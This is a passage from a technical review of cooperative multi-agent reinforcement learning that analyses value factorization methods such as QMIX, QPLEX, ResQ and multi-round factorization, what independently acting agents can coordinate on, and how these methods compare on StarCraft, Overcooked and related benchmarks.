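Weighted QMIX removes some bad stable points but not all. In the original 3-by-3 game, (B, B) remains stable with ε = 0.1, central weighting and α = 0.1. Full weight goes to (B, B) and to (A, A), the only joint action with a higher payoff, and all other joint actions get a weight of 0.1. The best fit that ranks A last has a weighted error of 0.38, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative, so the team's payoff stays at 0. Although (A, A) has ten times the weight of a joint action in which exactly one agent plays A, the agents sample such joint actions 58 times as often. According to the analysis, the optimum itself may not be stable under Weighted QMIX either, so a team that finds it can lose it again.

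QPLEX can represent any joint value function whose best joint actions match the agents' own best actions, but it has suboptimal stable points as well. It can't value any joint action above the greedy one. Suppose the greedy joint action in the variant game is (C, C), which pays 5. QPLEX can match every payoff below 5 exactly, but it can't value (A, A) above (C, C), so while (C, C) is greedy, the error is lowest when both are valued at 6.5. The upward pull from (A, A) and the downward pull from (C, C) then cancel, and no small change in the weights or utilities reduces the error.

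The mean squared error at this point is only 0.5. Another function in the same class has zero error and makes (A, A) the greedy joint action, but training has to pass through worse fits to reach it. The analysis also gives an example in which QPLEX has two suboptimal stable points while QMIX easily finds the optimum, so a larger function class can make training harder.

ResQ, from 2022, has a different weakness. It adds a residual that is never positive to a monotonic mixture, and a mask switches the residual off at the current greedy joint action. The agents act on the monotonic part alone. The analysis works through the variant game with the mask at the optimum, (A, A). Let the monotonic part be 8 everywhere except at (B, C), where it is 9:

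| Joint action | Monotonic part | Masked residual | Sum | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One agent plays A | 8 | −20 | −12 | −12 |
| (B, B) | 8 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| (B, C) | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| (C, B) | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| (C, C) | 8 | −3 | 5 | 5 |

(The paper prints −4 for the last residual, but the sum requires −3.) The fit is perfect, but the agents now play (B, C) and earn 0. Another perfect fit keeps them at (A, A), so the loss does not favor staying there. The analysis calls such a point weakly stable. It proves that under ResQ the optimum is always weakly stable and no other joint action is stable at all. The greedy action can therefore keep changing indefinitely.

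### Improving the choice in rounds

Making the optimum the only stable point would require knowing the optimum. The same researchers instead propose multi-round value factorization (MRVF), which only has to find something better than the last choice. In the first round, a monotonic mixture fits the joint values Q(a) as usual. If the greedy joint action of one round is ā, the next round fits the clipped gain

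max{Q(a) − Q(ā), 0}

In the variant game, the team picks (C, C) in the first round, which has a reward of 5. In the second round, the target is 3 for (A, A) and 0 for every other joint action. A monotonic mixture can represent these targets exactly by ranking A first for both agents, so the team picks (A, A). In the third round, all the targets are 0, so the choice is arbitrary. The team therefore stops when a round brings no improvement and plays the previous round's choice.

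Clipping works because a joint action with the lowest target can't be stable if exploration is rare enough. If it were stable, the fit would value it at roughly the lowest target and every other joint action at no more than that. Raising one better joint action to its true value would then reduce the error, and the fit could make this change because a function that is flat except for one raised joint action is always monotonic. Clipping gives the lowest target to every joint action that is no better than the last choice, so training can only settle on a better one. Because there are finitely many joint actions, the sequence of choices must end at the optimum.

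The argument assumes that the team explores as a unit, replacing the whole joint action with a random one with probability ε. If agents explore separately, they deviate together much less often than one deviates alone, and this imbalance kept the team at (B, B). The argument also assumes accurate joint values and an exact monotonic fit, and neural networks provide neither.

Unlike QMIX, MRVF also requires the agents to exchange their intended actions before every move, because each agent's network takes the whole team's choice from the previous round as an input. The network for joint values determines when the rounds stop, and it receives the true state of the game on all but two of the StarCraft maps.

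### How the multi-round method performed

MRVF, QTRAN, Weighted QMIX and QMIX were compared on random one-step games in which the reward is positive only if all agents pick matching actions, and one agent's deviation brings a large loss. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions have positive rewards. MRVF found the best one in all cases, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX reached a moderate positive reward, and QMIX ended near the smallest positive one. With five agents, the other methods rarely earned a positive reward, while MRVF still found the optimum with high probability. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions have positive rewards, and MRVF often failed too, though it did better than the rest.

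In the hunt, every method did well without a penalty. At a penalty of 2, Weighted QMIX still performed adequately and ResQ fluctuated. At a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing and ended near 0, while MRVF still caught prey. The share of decisions from the second round rose from 30% without a penalty to nearly 50% at the largest penalty. A version in which later rounds fitted the raw joint values instead of the clipped gains did worse, so the improvement isn't just due to the extra rounds.

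The StarCraft results are closer. The researchers counted the maps on which each method had the best or the worst final win rate, treating differences of up to 0.05 as ties:

| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q (another monotonic method) | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

The simpler monotonic methods beat most of the richer ones on these maps. The researchers explain that one agent's action rarely has much effect on the outcome of a battle. When two agents do need to attack the same enemy, the weakest enemy is usually also the best target on average, so monotonic mixing picks it. They credit MRVF's small advantage to the extra information agents get from each other's intended actions.

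Weighted QMIX may be better than its score in this table suggests. The comparison used α = 0.1 in every environment. That value worked well in the hunt in 2020, but Rashid and colleagues had found that much larger values worked better in StarCraft. The researchers who ran the comparison name the loss of data from low weights as one reason for the poor results, and they found that a different joint network and team-wide exploration improved the method on one map.

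### Mixing without the constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* tests the opposite approach, keeping QMIX's network but letting its weights have any sign. The agents' own best actions then need not match the best joint action. In the original 3-by-3 game, give each agent a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B and C, and let x be the sum of the two utilities. A mixing network that outputs 8 at x = 0, −12 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2 reproduces every payoff, but each agent picks B or C because its utility is higher, so the team earns 0 instead of 8.

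The paper's hypothesis is that ε-greedy exploration steers training away from such solutions. Its researchers tried two games. The first replaces the 8 in the 3-by-3 game with 12. In the second, (A, A) also pays 12, any joint action with a C pays 10, and the rest pay 0. The team's choices after training were:

| Method | Payoff earned, first game | Payoff earned, second game | All payoffs reproduced |
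|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained mixing | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| QTRAN | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| QPLEX | 12 | 12 | No |
| QMIX | 0 | 10 | No |

The paper counts QPLEX among the failures because its values for poor joint actions are far off, as low as −790 for a payoff of 10. But QPLEX's utilities still select the best joint action in both games, so the greater accuracy of unconstrained mixing doesn't lead to better joint actions here.

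For StarCraft and simulated football, the researchers also changed the learning target and added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The usual target uses the highest joint value in the next state, but the agents' individual best actions no longer reliably identify it. The researchers instead used the value of the joint action the team actually took next, averaged over several horizons, a scheme known as TD(λ). The bonus is the error of a network trained to predict the output of another, fixed network. This error is large in new states.

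With both additions, the method outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, over five runs each. In the appendix's ablations, however, dropping the constraint without the additions gave very poor results on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the hardest StarCraft maps. Neither addition consistently helped ordinary QMIX, so the gain seems to come from the combination rather than simply from a better target or more exploration, though QPLEX and QTRAN didn't get the same additions. On two other maps, the method learned more slowly than QMIX and ended up about level with it.

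### The saddle-point theorem

The paper also offers a theorem to explain these results. It says that if a fit has zero loss but the wrong greedy actions, it is a saddle point, from which training escapes, while a fit with zero loss and the right greedy actions is stable. The theorem can't be right for the loss that the paper states. That loss is

L(q) = Σ_a μ(a; q) · [Q(a) − Q̂(a; q)]²

where q lists all the agents' utilities and μ is the probability that the agents, who mostly follow those utilities, choose a. Every probability and every square is at least zero, so L is never negative. A point with zero loss is therefore a global minimum. At a saddle point, the loss has to fall in some direction, and here it has nowhere lower to go.

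The second derivatives confirm this. Moving the utilities a small distance t in direction v changes the fitted values by about t·∇Q̂(a)·v. Since all the errors start at zero, the loss becomes approximately

t² · Σ_a μ(a; q) · [∇Q̂(a) · v]²

The changes in μ drop out because they multiply errors that are already zero. The curvature is therefore zero or positive in every direction, whether or not the greedy actions are right. The paper derives a squared term of this kind in its proof that the good solutions are stable, and that step does not assume the greedy actions are right.

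For the bad solutions, the paper instead states a curvature of about −(2/τ) times the payoff the team would gain by switching to the best joint action, where τ is a small number that sets how much the agents explore. It justifies this only by remarking that a second-order expansion gives the result. The proof also assumes that a team at a suboptimal joint action can always improve when one agent switches to its part of the best one. But in the paper's own first game, switching one agent to A at (B, B) lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. Even if the formula were correct, it would give a positive curvature there.

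In a one-shot game with fixed payoffs, the actual training algorithm also cannot leave a zero-loss point. Every sample there has an error of zero, so no update changes anything, however much the agents explore. *Beyond Monotonicity* has a single preprint version, dated 12 November 2025, with no correction, and the version in the AAAI conference proceedings, published in March 2026, repeats the theorem unchanged.

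The experiments don't depend on the theorem. The paper reports that in two small games, unconstrained mixing reached a solution with the right greedy actions when the agents explored with an ε-greedy rule, but not when they explored uniformly. Exploration can influence which of many perfect fits training reaches first, because the errors are not zero until then. That would be enough to explain the difference, but it would not guarantee the same outcome from other starting values or in other games.

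In the paper's football experiments, the unconstrained method improved slowly at first and then sharply. The paper also uses the theorem to explain this, attributing the slow phase to time spent near saddle points. A team that has only just learned to score could produce the same curve, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

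## What agents with separate information can carry out

A team can learn exact joint values and still be unable to act on them, because each agent has to choose from its own history of observations and actions. Private information is the most obvious cause, but ties between equally good joint actions can cause similar failures, and so can agents receiving identical inputs. Papers often attribute all of these to independent action itself, but the remedies differ, and ties usually don't reduce the team's return.

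### A signal that only one agent sees

Suppose a fair coin sets a signal to 0 or 1, and only agent 1 sees it. Each agent then chooses 0 or 1, and the team receives a reward of 1 if both choices match the signal and 0 otherwise. A single controller that saw the signal would receive 1 every time. Agent 2 has the same history whichever way the coin lands, so it can't base its choice on the signal, and the team receives at most ½ on average.

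Individual-global-max (IGM) requires that, for every joint history, the agents' own best actions together form exactly the best joint actions. Here the best joint action is (0, 0) after one joint history and (1, 1) after the other. Agent 2's utility would have to rank 0 first in one case and 1 first in the other, but h_2 is the same in both, so Q_2(h_2, a_2) ranks the actions the same way. A better mixing function doesn't help, because agent 2 doesn't use it when acting. *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a lossy decomposition and proves that such cases exist.

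Richer mixing can make the learned values less accurate. On uniformly sampled data, the best additive fit assigns the team's greedy joint action a value of ½, which is what the team earns. Now suppose the function must satisfy IGM but can otherwise depend on the joint history in any way, and that agent 2 prefers 0. When the signal is 0, the function reproduces every payoff, including the 1 for (0, 0). When the signal is 1, it can't assign (1, 1) a higher value than the greedy joint action, which pays 0, so the best fit assigns both about ½. The greedy value then averages ¾, although the team still earns ½. A team using these values would choose this game over a sure reward of 0.6.

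### The global state in the mixing network

QMIX computes its mixing weights from the true state of the environment, so its joint value Q(h, s, a) depends on a state s that the agents may never see. IGM, however, is defined only in terms of histories.

Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the definition by averaging over the states that are possible given the joint history:

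argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1) × … × argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n) = argmax E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ]

This is stateful IGM. The average matters because the best action for a known state may not be the best one under uncertainty. Suppose agent 1 alone decides, and nobody sees the coin:

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| Tails | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Safe is never the best choice when the coin is in view, but it is the only good choice when the coin is not. In that case, if the joint values are correct, stateful IGM requires the agent's utility to rank Safe first.

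Marchesini and colleagues prove that QMIX satisfies stateful IGM. Its mixing network is monotonic for every state, so the agents' greedy joint action has the highest value in every state and therefore on average. The same argument works for QPLEX, which multiplies each agent's advantage by a positive weight. They found no such proof for Weighted QMIX, whose theory assumes that every agent sees the full state.

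They conclude that the state introduces no additional bias into QMIX. This holds for the agreement between the utilities and the joint value, but the state can still bias the team's choice of action. In the coin example, a QMIX network that receives the coin has to rank the three actions in the same order for heads and tails. If it ranks Left first, then Safe, then Right, it fits heads exactly and gives all three actions ⅓ on tails, for a total squared error of 200.7. The best fit with Safe first has an error of 240.5. Under the least-squares fit, the team therefore chooses Left (or, equally, Right), which earns 0 on average. Without the coin, the same network would fit the average payoffs and the team would choose Safe. QPLEX's class does better even with the coin, since it can rank Safe first with an error of 81.

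A second question is whether an implementation can still represent every joint value function that satisfies IGM:

| Method | Weights depend on | Satisfies stateful IGM | Covers the full IGM class |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | state | yes | no |
| QPLEX in theory | joint history | yes | yes |
| QPLEX in the usual code | state and joint action | yes | no |
| QFIX in theory | joint history, with or without the state | yes | yes, after averaging over states |
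| QFIX as tested | state and joint action | yes | no proof |

Suppose two joint histories lead to the same state, and agent 1's own history is the same in both. If agent 1 alone departs from its best action, state-only QPLEX must subtract the same amount for both joint histories, because the weight and agent 1's advantage are the same. IGM allows the two amounts to differ.

Marchesini and colleagues propose DuelMIX to recover the full class. It adds the joint history to the part of the joint value that doesn't depend on the actions. But that part shifts the values of all joint actions equally, so it can't change how much a departure lowers the value, and DuelMIX fails on the same example. Their proof uses a weight that should depend only on the state and the joint action, but sets it equal to a ratio that also depends on the agent's history.

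The state may matter less in practice than its wide use suggests. On one StarCraft-like map, where the maximum return is 20, researchers replaced the state with random noise or zeros and retuned the methods. QMIX averaged 15.8 with the state, 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros. QPLEX averaged 16.2 with the state, 18.0 with noise and 18.3 with zeros. Before the retuning, noise had clearly hurt QMIX.

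### Ties between best joint actions

IGM can also fail when no agent has private information. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu et al., 2022) studies a game called XOR. Two agents each choose 1 or 2, and the team receives a reward of 1 only if the choices differ, so the best joint actions are (1, 2) and (2, 1).

In any decomposition that satisfies IGM, the best joint actions form a product set, which contains every combination of one agent's best actions with the other's. If agent 1 strictly prefers action 1, the set excludes (2, 1), and if both agents are indifferent, it includes all four joint actions. No product set consists of exactly this game's two best joint actions, so no such decomposition reproduces these payoffs. Fu and colleagues fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the game with uniform data, and none reached zero error.

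The theorem is correct, but the team needs only one of the two best joint actions. On uniform data, the best monotonic mixture gives 1 to one of them and ⅓ to the other three joint actions, and a team that acts on it earns 1. QPLEX's class can give 1 to (1, 2), 0.999 to (2, 1) and 0 to the rest, and its error can be made as small as one likes by moving 0.999 closer to 1. VDN's best fit to uniform data is ½ for every joint action, which gives the team no guidance. But if the agents happen to settle on (1, 2) and explore only a little, each agent earns more on average by staying with its action.

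In most of the six-agent games from the experiments of Castellini and colleagues, the set of best joint actions also isn't a product of one action set per agent. Dispersion has 20 best joint actions and Platonia has six. Exact IGM therefore fails in both games, but that isn't why Platonia is hard, since the agents only need to play one of the six.

Fu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that value decomposition can fail where policy gradients succeed. A policy-gradient method directly adjusts the probabilities of the agents' actions to raise the expected reward. They prove that such a method can learn an optimal policy for XOR with a separate policy for each agent. Their better evidence comes from a longer game called Bridge, in which two agents have to swap ends across a bridge too narrow for both, so one must step aside. Policy gradients with separate policies reached the best possible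 return, −0.48, in all three runs, while QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, with large differences between runs. The XOR theorem doesn't explain this gap, since a team can act perfectly without representing every tie.

Ties do cost something when agents that trained apart have to work together. As Garrido-Merchán notes, agents whose values satisfy IGM need no shared random seed or tie-breaking convention. Where exact IGM is impossible, training has to supply a convention, and another team's training may supply a different one. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) gives this example:

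| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that trains together earns 2 by settling on either (A, A) or (B, B). If agents from many such teams are paired at random, half the pairs mismatch and the average reward is 0. Agents that always play C earn only 1, but they earn it whether paired with their own teammates or with C-playing agents from other teams.

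### Agents that share a network

Many methods train one network for all agents, which saves parameters and lets each agent learn from the others' experience. If two agents with the same network receive the same input, they compute the same utilities, so in XOR they make the same choice and earn 0. If they instead randomise independently, each playing 1 with probability α, they differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most ½.

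Fu and colleagues prove this limit. One remedy is to add an identifier to each agent's input, such as a vector with a 1 in that agent's position and zeros elsewhere. The shared network can then learn different behaviour for each agent. In Bridge, a shared policy without identifiers averaged −0.64, and one with identifiers reached the optimum. On ten StarCraft II maps, identifiers raised the median win rate on nine, in one case from 35% to 89%. Fully separate networks were about as good on some maps but much worse on several others, where each network had less data to learn from.

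Identifiers also affect learning. When *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed them from independent learners, the prediction error fell at first but its variance never settled. All the agents were changing in the same way at the same time, much like the two-way switching that a pairwise fit can cause in Dispersion.

### Action-Graph Policies

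Gupta and colleagues argue that independent execution is a bottleneck which no value function can remove. Their illustration is a team of five drones, exactly two of which must climb. If each climbs with probability p, then exactly two climb with probability

10 · p² · (1 − p)³

The maximum is 0.3456, at p = 0.4, so they say that even the best independent policies fail nearly 65% of the time.

The formula assumes that every drone uses the same p. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the other three never do, the team succeeds every time. Agents that can be told apart can carry out any single joint action, because it consists of one fixed choice per agent. Randomising together would not increase their expected payoff, which would be an average over the payoffs of single joint actions and so could not exceed the best of them. The 0.3456 is therefore a limit on identical agents with identical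 inputs, like the ½ in XOR.

Action-Graph Policies, the proposed method, doesn't clearly escape this limit. Its attention network compares all the agents' available actions and gives each agent a summary. Each node is one action of one agent, encoded together with that agent's observation. All agents share the same networks. As the paper describes the method, five drones with identical observations would therefore get identical summaries and all make the same choice, unless their observations included identifiers.

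The paper's proofs run into similar trouble:

- To show that independent policies can be suboptimal, it uses a game in which both agents must match a state that neither of them sees. Independent agents earn at most ½, but so do agents with Action-Graph Policies, whose summaries come from the same uninformative observations.
- To show that its policies are strictly more expressive, it uses a game that pays 1 when two agents choose the same action. Two independent agents that always play 0 solve it.
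- A further proof asks the team to pick one of N agents uniformly at random. The method is supposed to do this with a shared random number, but its summaries are a fixed function of the observations, so there is no shared randomness to draw on.

The claim of greater expressiveness is still true, but for a different reason. The summaries let each agent's choice depend on what the other agents observe. In the signal game, agent 1's observation would reach agent 2, so the team could earn 1.

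### What the experiments test

In the main experiment, agents do have private information. Each of six agents privately receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the two with the highest numbers must act while the others don't. The team earns 1 if exactly the right two act and −1 otherwise. Fixed roles don't help, because any given pair is the right one in only 1 of 15 games on average. If every agent acts when its number is above ⅔, the right two act with probability 0.329, since whenever exactly two numbers exceed the threshold they are the two highest. The paper gives 0.329 as the limit for independent policies, although its derivation again assumes that all agents act with the same probability.

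Action-Graph Policies succeeded in 95.7% of games. The other methods ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG), which learns a payoff for each pair of agents. In a second version, the team received a penalty when two agents with similar numbers both acted. Action-Graph Policies again succeeded about 96% of the time, and the other methods did much worse than before. The abstract gives success rates of 80–95% for Action-Graph Policies and 10–25% for the other methods, but some of the other methods did better than that in the first version.

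Gupta and colleagues attribute DCG's result above the limit to random policies, finite samples and centralised training. But DCG's agents exchange messages before they act, so the limit doesn't apply to them. Pairwise components are enough to solve this game. Each pair's component adds 1 if only the agent with the higher number acts and subtracts 1 if only the other one does. The sum also subtracts 2 for each agent that acts. An agent that acts then contributes the count of agents with lower numbers, minus the count with higher numbers, minus 2. This comes to 3 for the highest number, 1 for the second highest, −1 for the third and less for the rest, so the sum is largest when exactly the right two act. DCG's 45% therefore reflects what training found, not a limit on what pairwise components can represent.

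Two ablations suggest that the gain comes from shared information. Performance fell to the level of independent methods both when the researchers cut the links between different agents' nodes and when they removed the graph altogether. But the links carry encoded observations as well as actions, so these tests can't show whether comparing actions adds anything to sharing observations. In the first version of the game, sharing the six numbers would be enough, since each agent could then count how many are higher than its own.

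The paper also reports the highest final return on all six tasks in a set of simulated particle worlds. One of them, Speaker-Listener, resembles the signal game but is longer. One agent, the speaker, sees which landmark is the target but can't move, and the other can move but doesn't know the target. The speaker can send messages, so even independent policies can solve the task if they learn a code.

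### Communication and ordered choice

To overcome the limit imposed by private information, agents have to share that information during execution. In the signal game, one bit from agent 1 is enough, because agent 2's utility can then depend on that bit and ordinary utilities satisfy IGM again.

Action-Graph Policies require much more than one bit of communication. Before every move, each agent must send an encoding of its observation and available actions to the other agents or a central computer. With ten agents and ten actions each, the graph has 100 nodes, and each attention head compares 10,000 pairs of nodes in every layer. The method used four heads and two layers, which makes 80,000 comparisons per decision. One computer can do this easily, but it is harder for robots communicating by radio.

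In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) add learned messages to VDN and QMIX, so that each agent chooses actions from its own history and the messages it receives. An extra training loss encourages messages that help predict the agents' next observations. They then compress the messages with a standard signal-processing transform that discards some of the data. They report that the agents still perform well under substantial compression, so agents may not need to share everything they observe.

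The other option is to have agents choose in a fixed order. Fu and colleagues let each agent see the actions of those before it, and tested this on a version of XOR with four agents and four actions, where all the agents must choose different actions. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 succeed. Policies that chose in order learned to use all 24, while independent policies settled on one. Both kinds of team solve the game, so here the fixed order adds variety but doesn't increase reward. It also requires agents to communicate their choices and wait their turn, and Fu and colleagues found that training was slower, especially with many agents.

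Someone also has to set the order in which the agents choose their actions. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that for truly identical agents, agreeing on who goes first is the same problem as breaking the symmetry. A designer who can number the agents in advance solves both problems, and in XOR the numbering alone is enough for the agents to coordinate.

When agents have private information, the order in which they act can change the team's payoff. In the signal game, if agent 1 goes first, it plays the signal, agent 2 copies it, and the team earns 1. If agent 2 goes first, the team again earns only ½.

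## Tasks with many steps: when decomposition survives and what benchmarks show

In a one-shot game, the joint Q-function is the payoff table. In a longer task, it also includes the value of the state the team reaches next, and agents can affect each other through that state. The joint Q-function can therefore need a component that depends on the whole team's actions, even if the reward is a sum of single-agent terms.

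### Long tasks whose values are exact sums

The simplest case is a team whose members never meet. Suppose each agent i has its own state s_i, its next state depends only on s_i and its own action a_i, and the team reward is r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_n(s_n, a_n). The optimal Q-function is then

Q*(s, a) = Q*_1(s_1, a_1) + … + Q*_n(s_n, a_n)

where Q*_i is what agent i would learn if it were alone and received only its own reward. The proof works backwards from the last step. With one decision left, Q* is the reward, which is a sum. With more decisions left, suppose the value of the next state is a sum with one term per agent. The expected value of agent i's term depends only on s_i and a_i, and each action appears in one term, so the maximum over joint actions splits as well. The values one step earlier are therefore also a sum.

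The decomposition holds even when the agents' next states are correlated, as long as neither agent's action changes the other's transition probabilities. For example, the same cloudburst may delay two delivery robots on separate routes. Their values still add because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are correlated.

A sum can also be exact when the agents share one state. Suppose the environment picks one agent at random at every step, and only that agent's action moves the state. The transition probabilities are then an average of n single-agent terms, and

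Q*(s, a) = Σ_i [ r_i(s, a_i) + (γ/n) Σ_s′ P_i(s′ | s, a_i) V*(s′) ]

This is a sum with one component per agent whatever the values V* look like, though every agent has to see s.

In *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022) call the games where value decomposition is valid "decomposable games". They prove that fitted Q-iteration reaches an optimal Q-function in these games, and they derive convergence rates for deep networks. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly computes targets from its current estimate of the Q-function and fits a new estimate to them.

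### How the components widen on a chain

Koller and Parr pointed out in 1999 that a compact description of a task doesn't guarantee a compact value function, although they argued that the value function is often close to a sum of local terms. A line of four machines shows how the structure gets lost.

Agent i either tends machine i (a_i = 1) or leaves it alone (a_i = 0). A machine keeps running only if its agent tends it and both it and the machine to its left are running now. The first machine has no left neighbour. After each step, the team earns 1 for every running machine.

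Suppose all four machines are running, and ignore discounting. With one decision left, the joint Q-function is a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄. With more decisions left, the best plan is to tend every machine from the next step on, so the later rewards depend on which machines survive the current step. Each extra decision adds these terms:

| Decisions left | Terms added | Agents in the largest term |
|---|---|---|
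| 1 | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ | 1 |
| 2 | a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ | 2 |
| 3 | a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + a₂a₃a₄ | 3 |
| 4 | a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + a₁a₂a₃a₄ | 4 |

The term a₁a₂ appears with two decisions left because machine 2 can run through the second step only if machines 1 and 2 both survive the first. Every row comes from the one above it by a Bellman backup, which adds the current reward to the expected value of the next state. On this chain, each backup adds one agent to the largest group, but it would add two if a machine needed both of its neighbours.

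Guestrin, Koller and Parr avoided this growth in 2001 by choosing the value's local functions in advance, for example one for each running machine. A backup then widens each function only to the machines that directly affect it, and the planner searches for weights on the chosen functions that approximately satisfy the Bellman equation. The components stay small, but the approximation leaves out wider interactions.

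Noise can make those interactions unimportant. Suppose a machine that meets all the conditions still breaks down one time in ten, independently of the others, and γ is 0.99. The coefficient is then 0.72 for the two-agent terms that first appear with two decisions left, 0.52 for the first three-agent terms, 0.20 for the first five-agent terms and, in a longer line, less than 0.003 for the first ten-agent terms. *Locality Matters* (2021) uses the same idea to justify a truncated decomposition for teams in which the reward is a sum and the agents' influence on one another decays exponentially with distance.

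### How fitting errors accumulate

When the components are too small, the learner fits each set of targets with some error, and the next targets inherit it. In the machine line, suppose every agent sees all the machines, every joint action is equally frequent, and the learner uses a sum with one component per agent. The best additive fit to a₁a₂ gives ¾ instead of 1 when both agents act, so the sum undervalues tending everything:

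| Decisions left | True value of tending all four | Best sum fitted to the true values | Sum fitted to its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 9.56 |

The gap between the last two columns comes from bootstrapping. The learner that builds its own targets uses values that are already too low for the states it might reach, and the new fit lowers its estimates further.

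The team still acts correctly here, because the sum is higher for tending than for not tending. The error is also much smaller if each agent already tends its machine 95% of the time. With two decisions left, it falls from 0.75 to 0.0075, because the data then come almost entirely from the joint action in which every agent tends. The team goes wrong when it has to choose between an undervalued state and another option. This happened in the two-step game of Rashid and colleagues, where agents trained with VDN undervalued the better game and chose a guaranteed 7 over an 8.

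If every fit stays within ε of its targets, the final error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 100ε, and a team that acts on these values can lose up to 20,000ε of return, compared with 2ε in a one-shot game. Real losses are usually far smaller. But the fits don't always stay within ε of their targets, since Wang and colleagues have shown that the values of a linear factorisation can diverge.

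A similar bound holds for nearly decomposable tasks. Suppose interference between agents changes at most a fraction δ of the transition probabilities of a decomposable task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal Q-functions with and without interference differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ)². For δ = 1%, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where values go up to 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, where values go up to 100, so it barely limits the difference. Rare interference can matter more over longer horizons. Two robots that collide in 1% of their steps can mostly ignore each other over ten steps, but not over a hundred if a collision breaks them permanently.

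Dou and colleagues also prove that learning converges to the optimum in games that aren't decomposable, provided that the learner projects its Q-function into the decomposable class in every round. The projected function can't always end up equal to the true one, since no sum of single-agent components matches the 3-by-3 game.

Targets can also be too high. The learner takes the maximum of noisy estimates, which tends to be one with a positive error. Suppose each agent has three actions with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. A sum over 20 agents adds up 20 of these maxima, so the target is about 17 too high. With the correction from *QSIM* (2026), which weights actions by their similarity, QMIX won more often on average on large StarCraft maps and varied much less between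 runs.

### Comparisons up to 2023

Researchers cannot compute the true joint Q-function of a StarCraft battle, so they compare returns and win rates. The main test has been the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) of 2019, in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. SMACv2, from 2023, randomises unit types and starting positions. SMAX recreates both for fast training on graphics processors and has a stronger built-in opponent. The other common benchmark is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen.

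Many of the competing methods use policy gradients. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy in small steps, guided by a critic, a network that estimates expected future reward. In independent PPO each agent has its own critic, while in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) the critic receives the whole team's information during training.

In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues found that a sum of local Q-functions beat both independent learners and a single joint learner on their tasks. In 2020, however, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues found that independent PPO matched or beat the joint methods of the time on SMAC with little tuning. In 2021, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues compared independent learners, joint critics and value decomposition on a broad set of cooperative tasks, and no family was best on all of them. The same year, Hu and colleagues found that QMIX with tuned implementation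 details outperformed newer variants meant to improve on it by relaxing monotonicity.

These results are old, and the methods and simulators have changed since. But as Hu and colleagues warned, a gap between two methods may still come from learning rates, exploration schedules or normalisation rather than from what the methods can represent.

*JaxMARL* (2023) introduced a suite of fast environments, including SMAX and a version of Overcooked in which both cooks see the whole kitchen. On Overcooked, independent PPO did better than VDN and independent Q-learning over ten runs. The experiment left out MAPPO and QMIX because a critic that sees the whole state has no more information than the cooks do.

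### Parallelised Q-learning with a sum

A new way of training soon changed the ranking on both SMAX and Overcooked. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced parallelised Q-learning (PQN), which runs many copies of the environment at once, trains on the data they produce, then discards it. PQN needs no replay memory and no target network (a delayed copy of the network that ordinary deep Q-learning uses to compute steadier targets). It stabilises training by normalising the outputs of the network's layers instead. For teams, PQN adds up the agents' individual Q-values, as VDN does.

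The learning target is also different:

R_t = r_t + γ [ λ R_{t+1} + (1 − λ) max Q(s_{t+1}, a′) ]

With λ = 0, this is the usual target. A larger λ gives more weight to rewards the team actually received and less to estimates that may be wrong. If the team acts greedily over a long trajectory, the worst-case error falls from ε/(1 − γ) to ε(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that is about 6ε instead of 100ε. In practice the agents also explore, and their random moves lower the rewards in the target.

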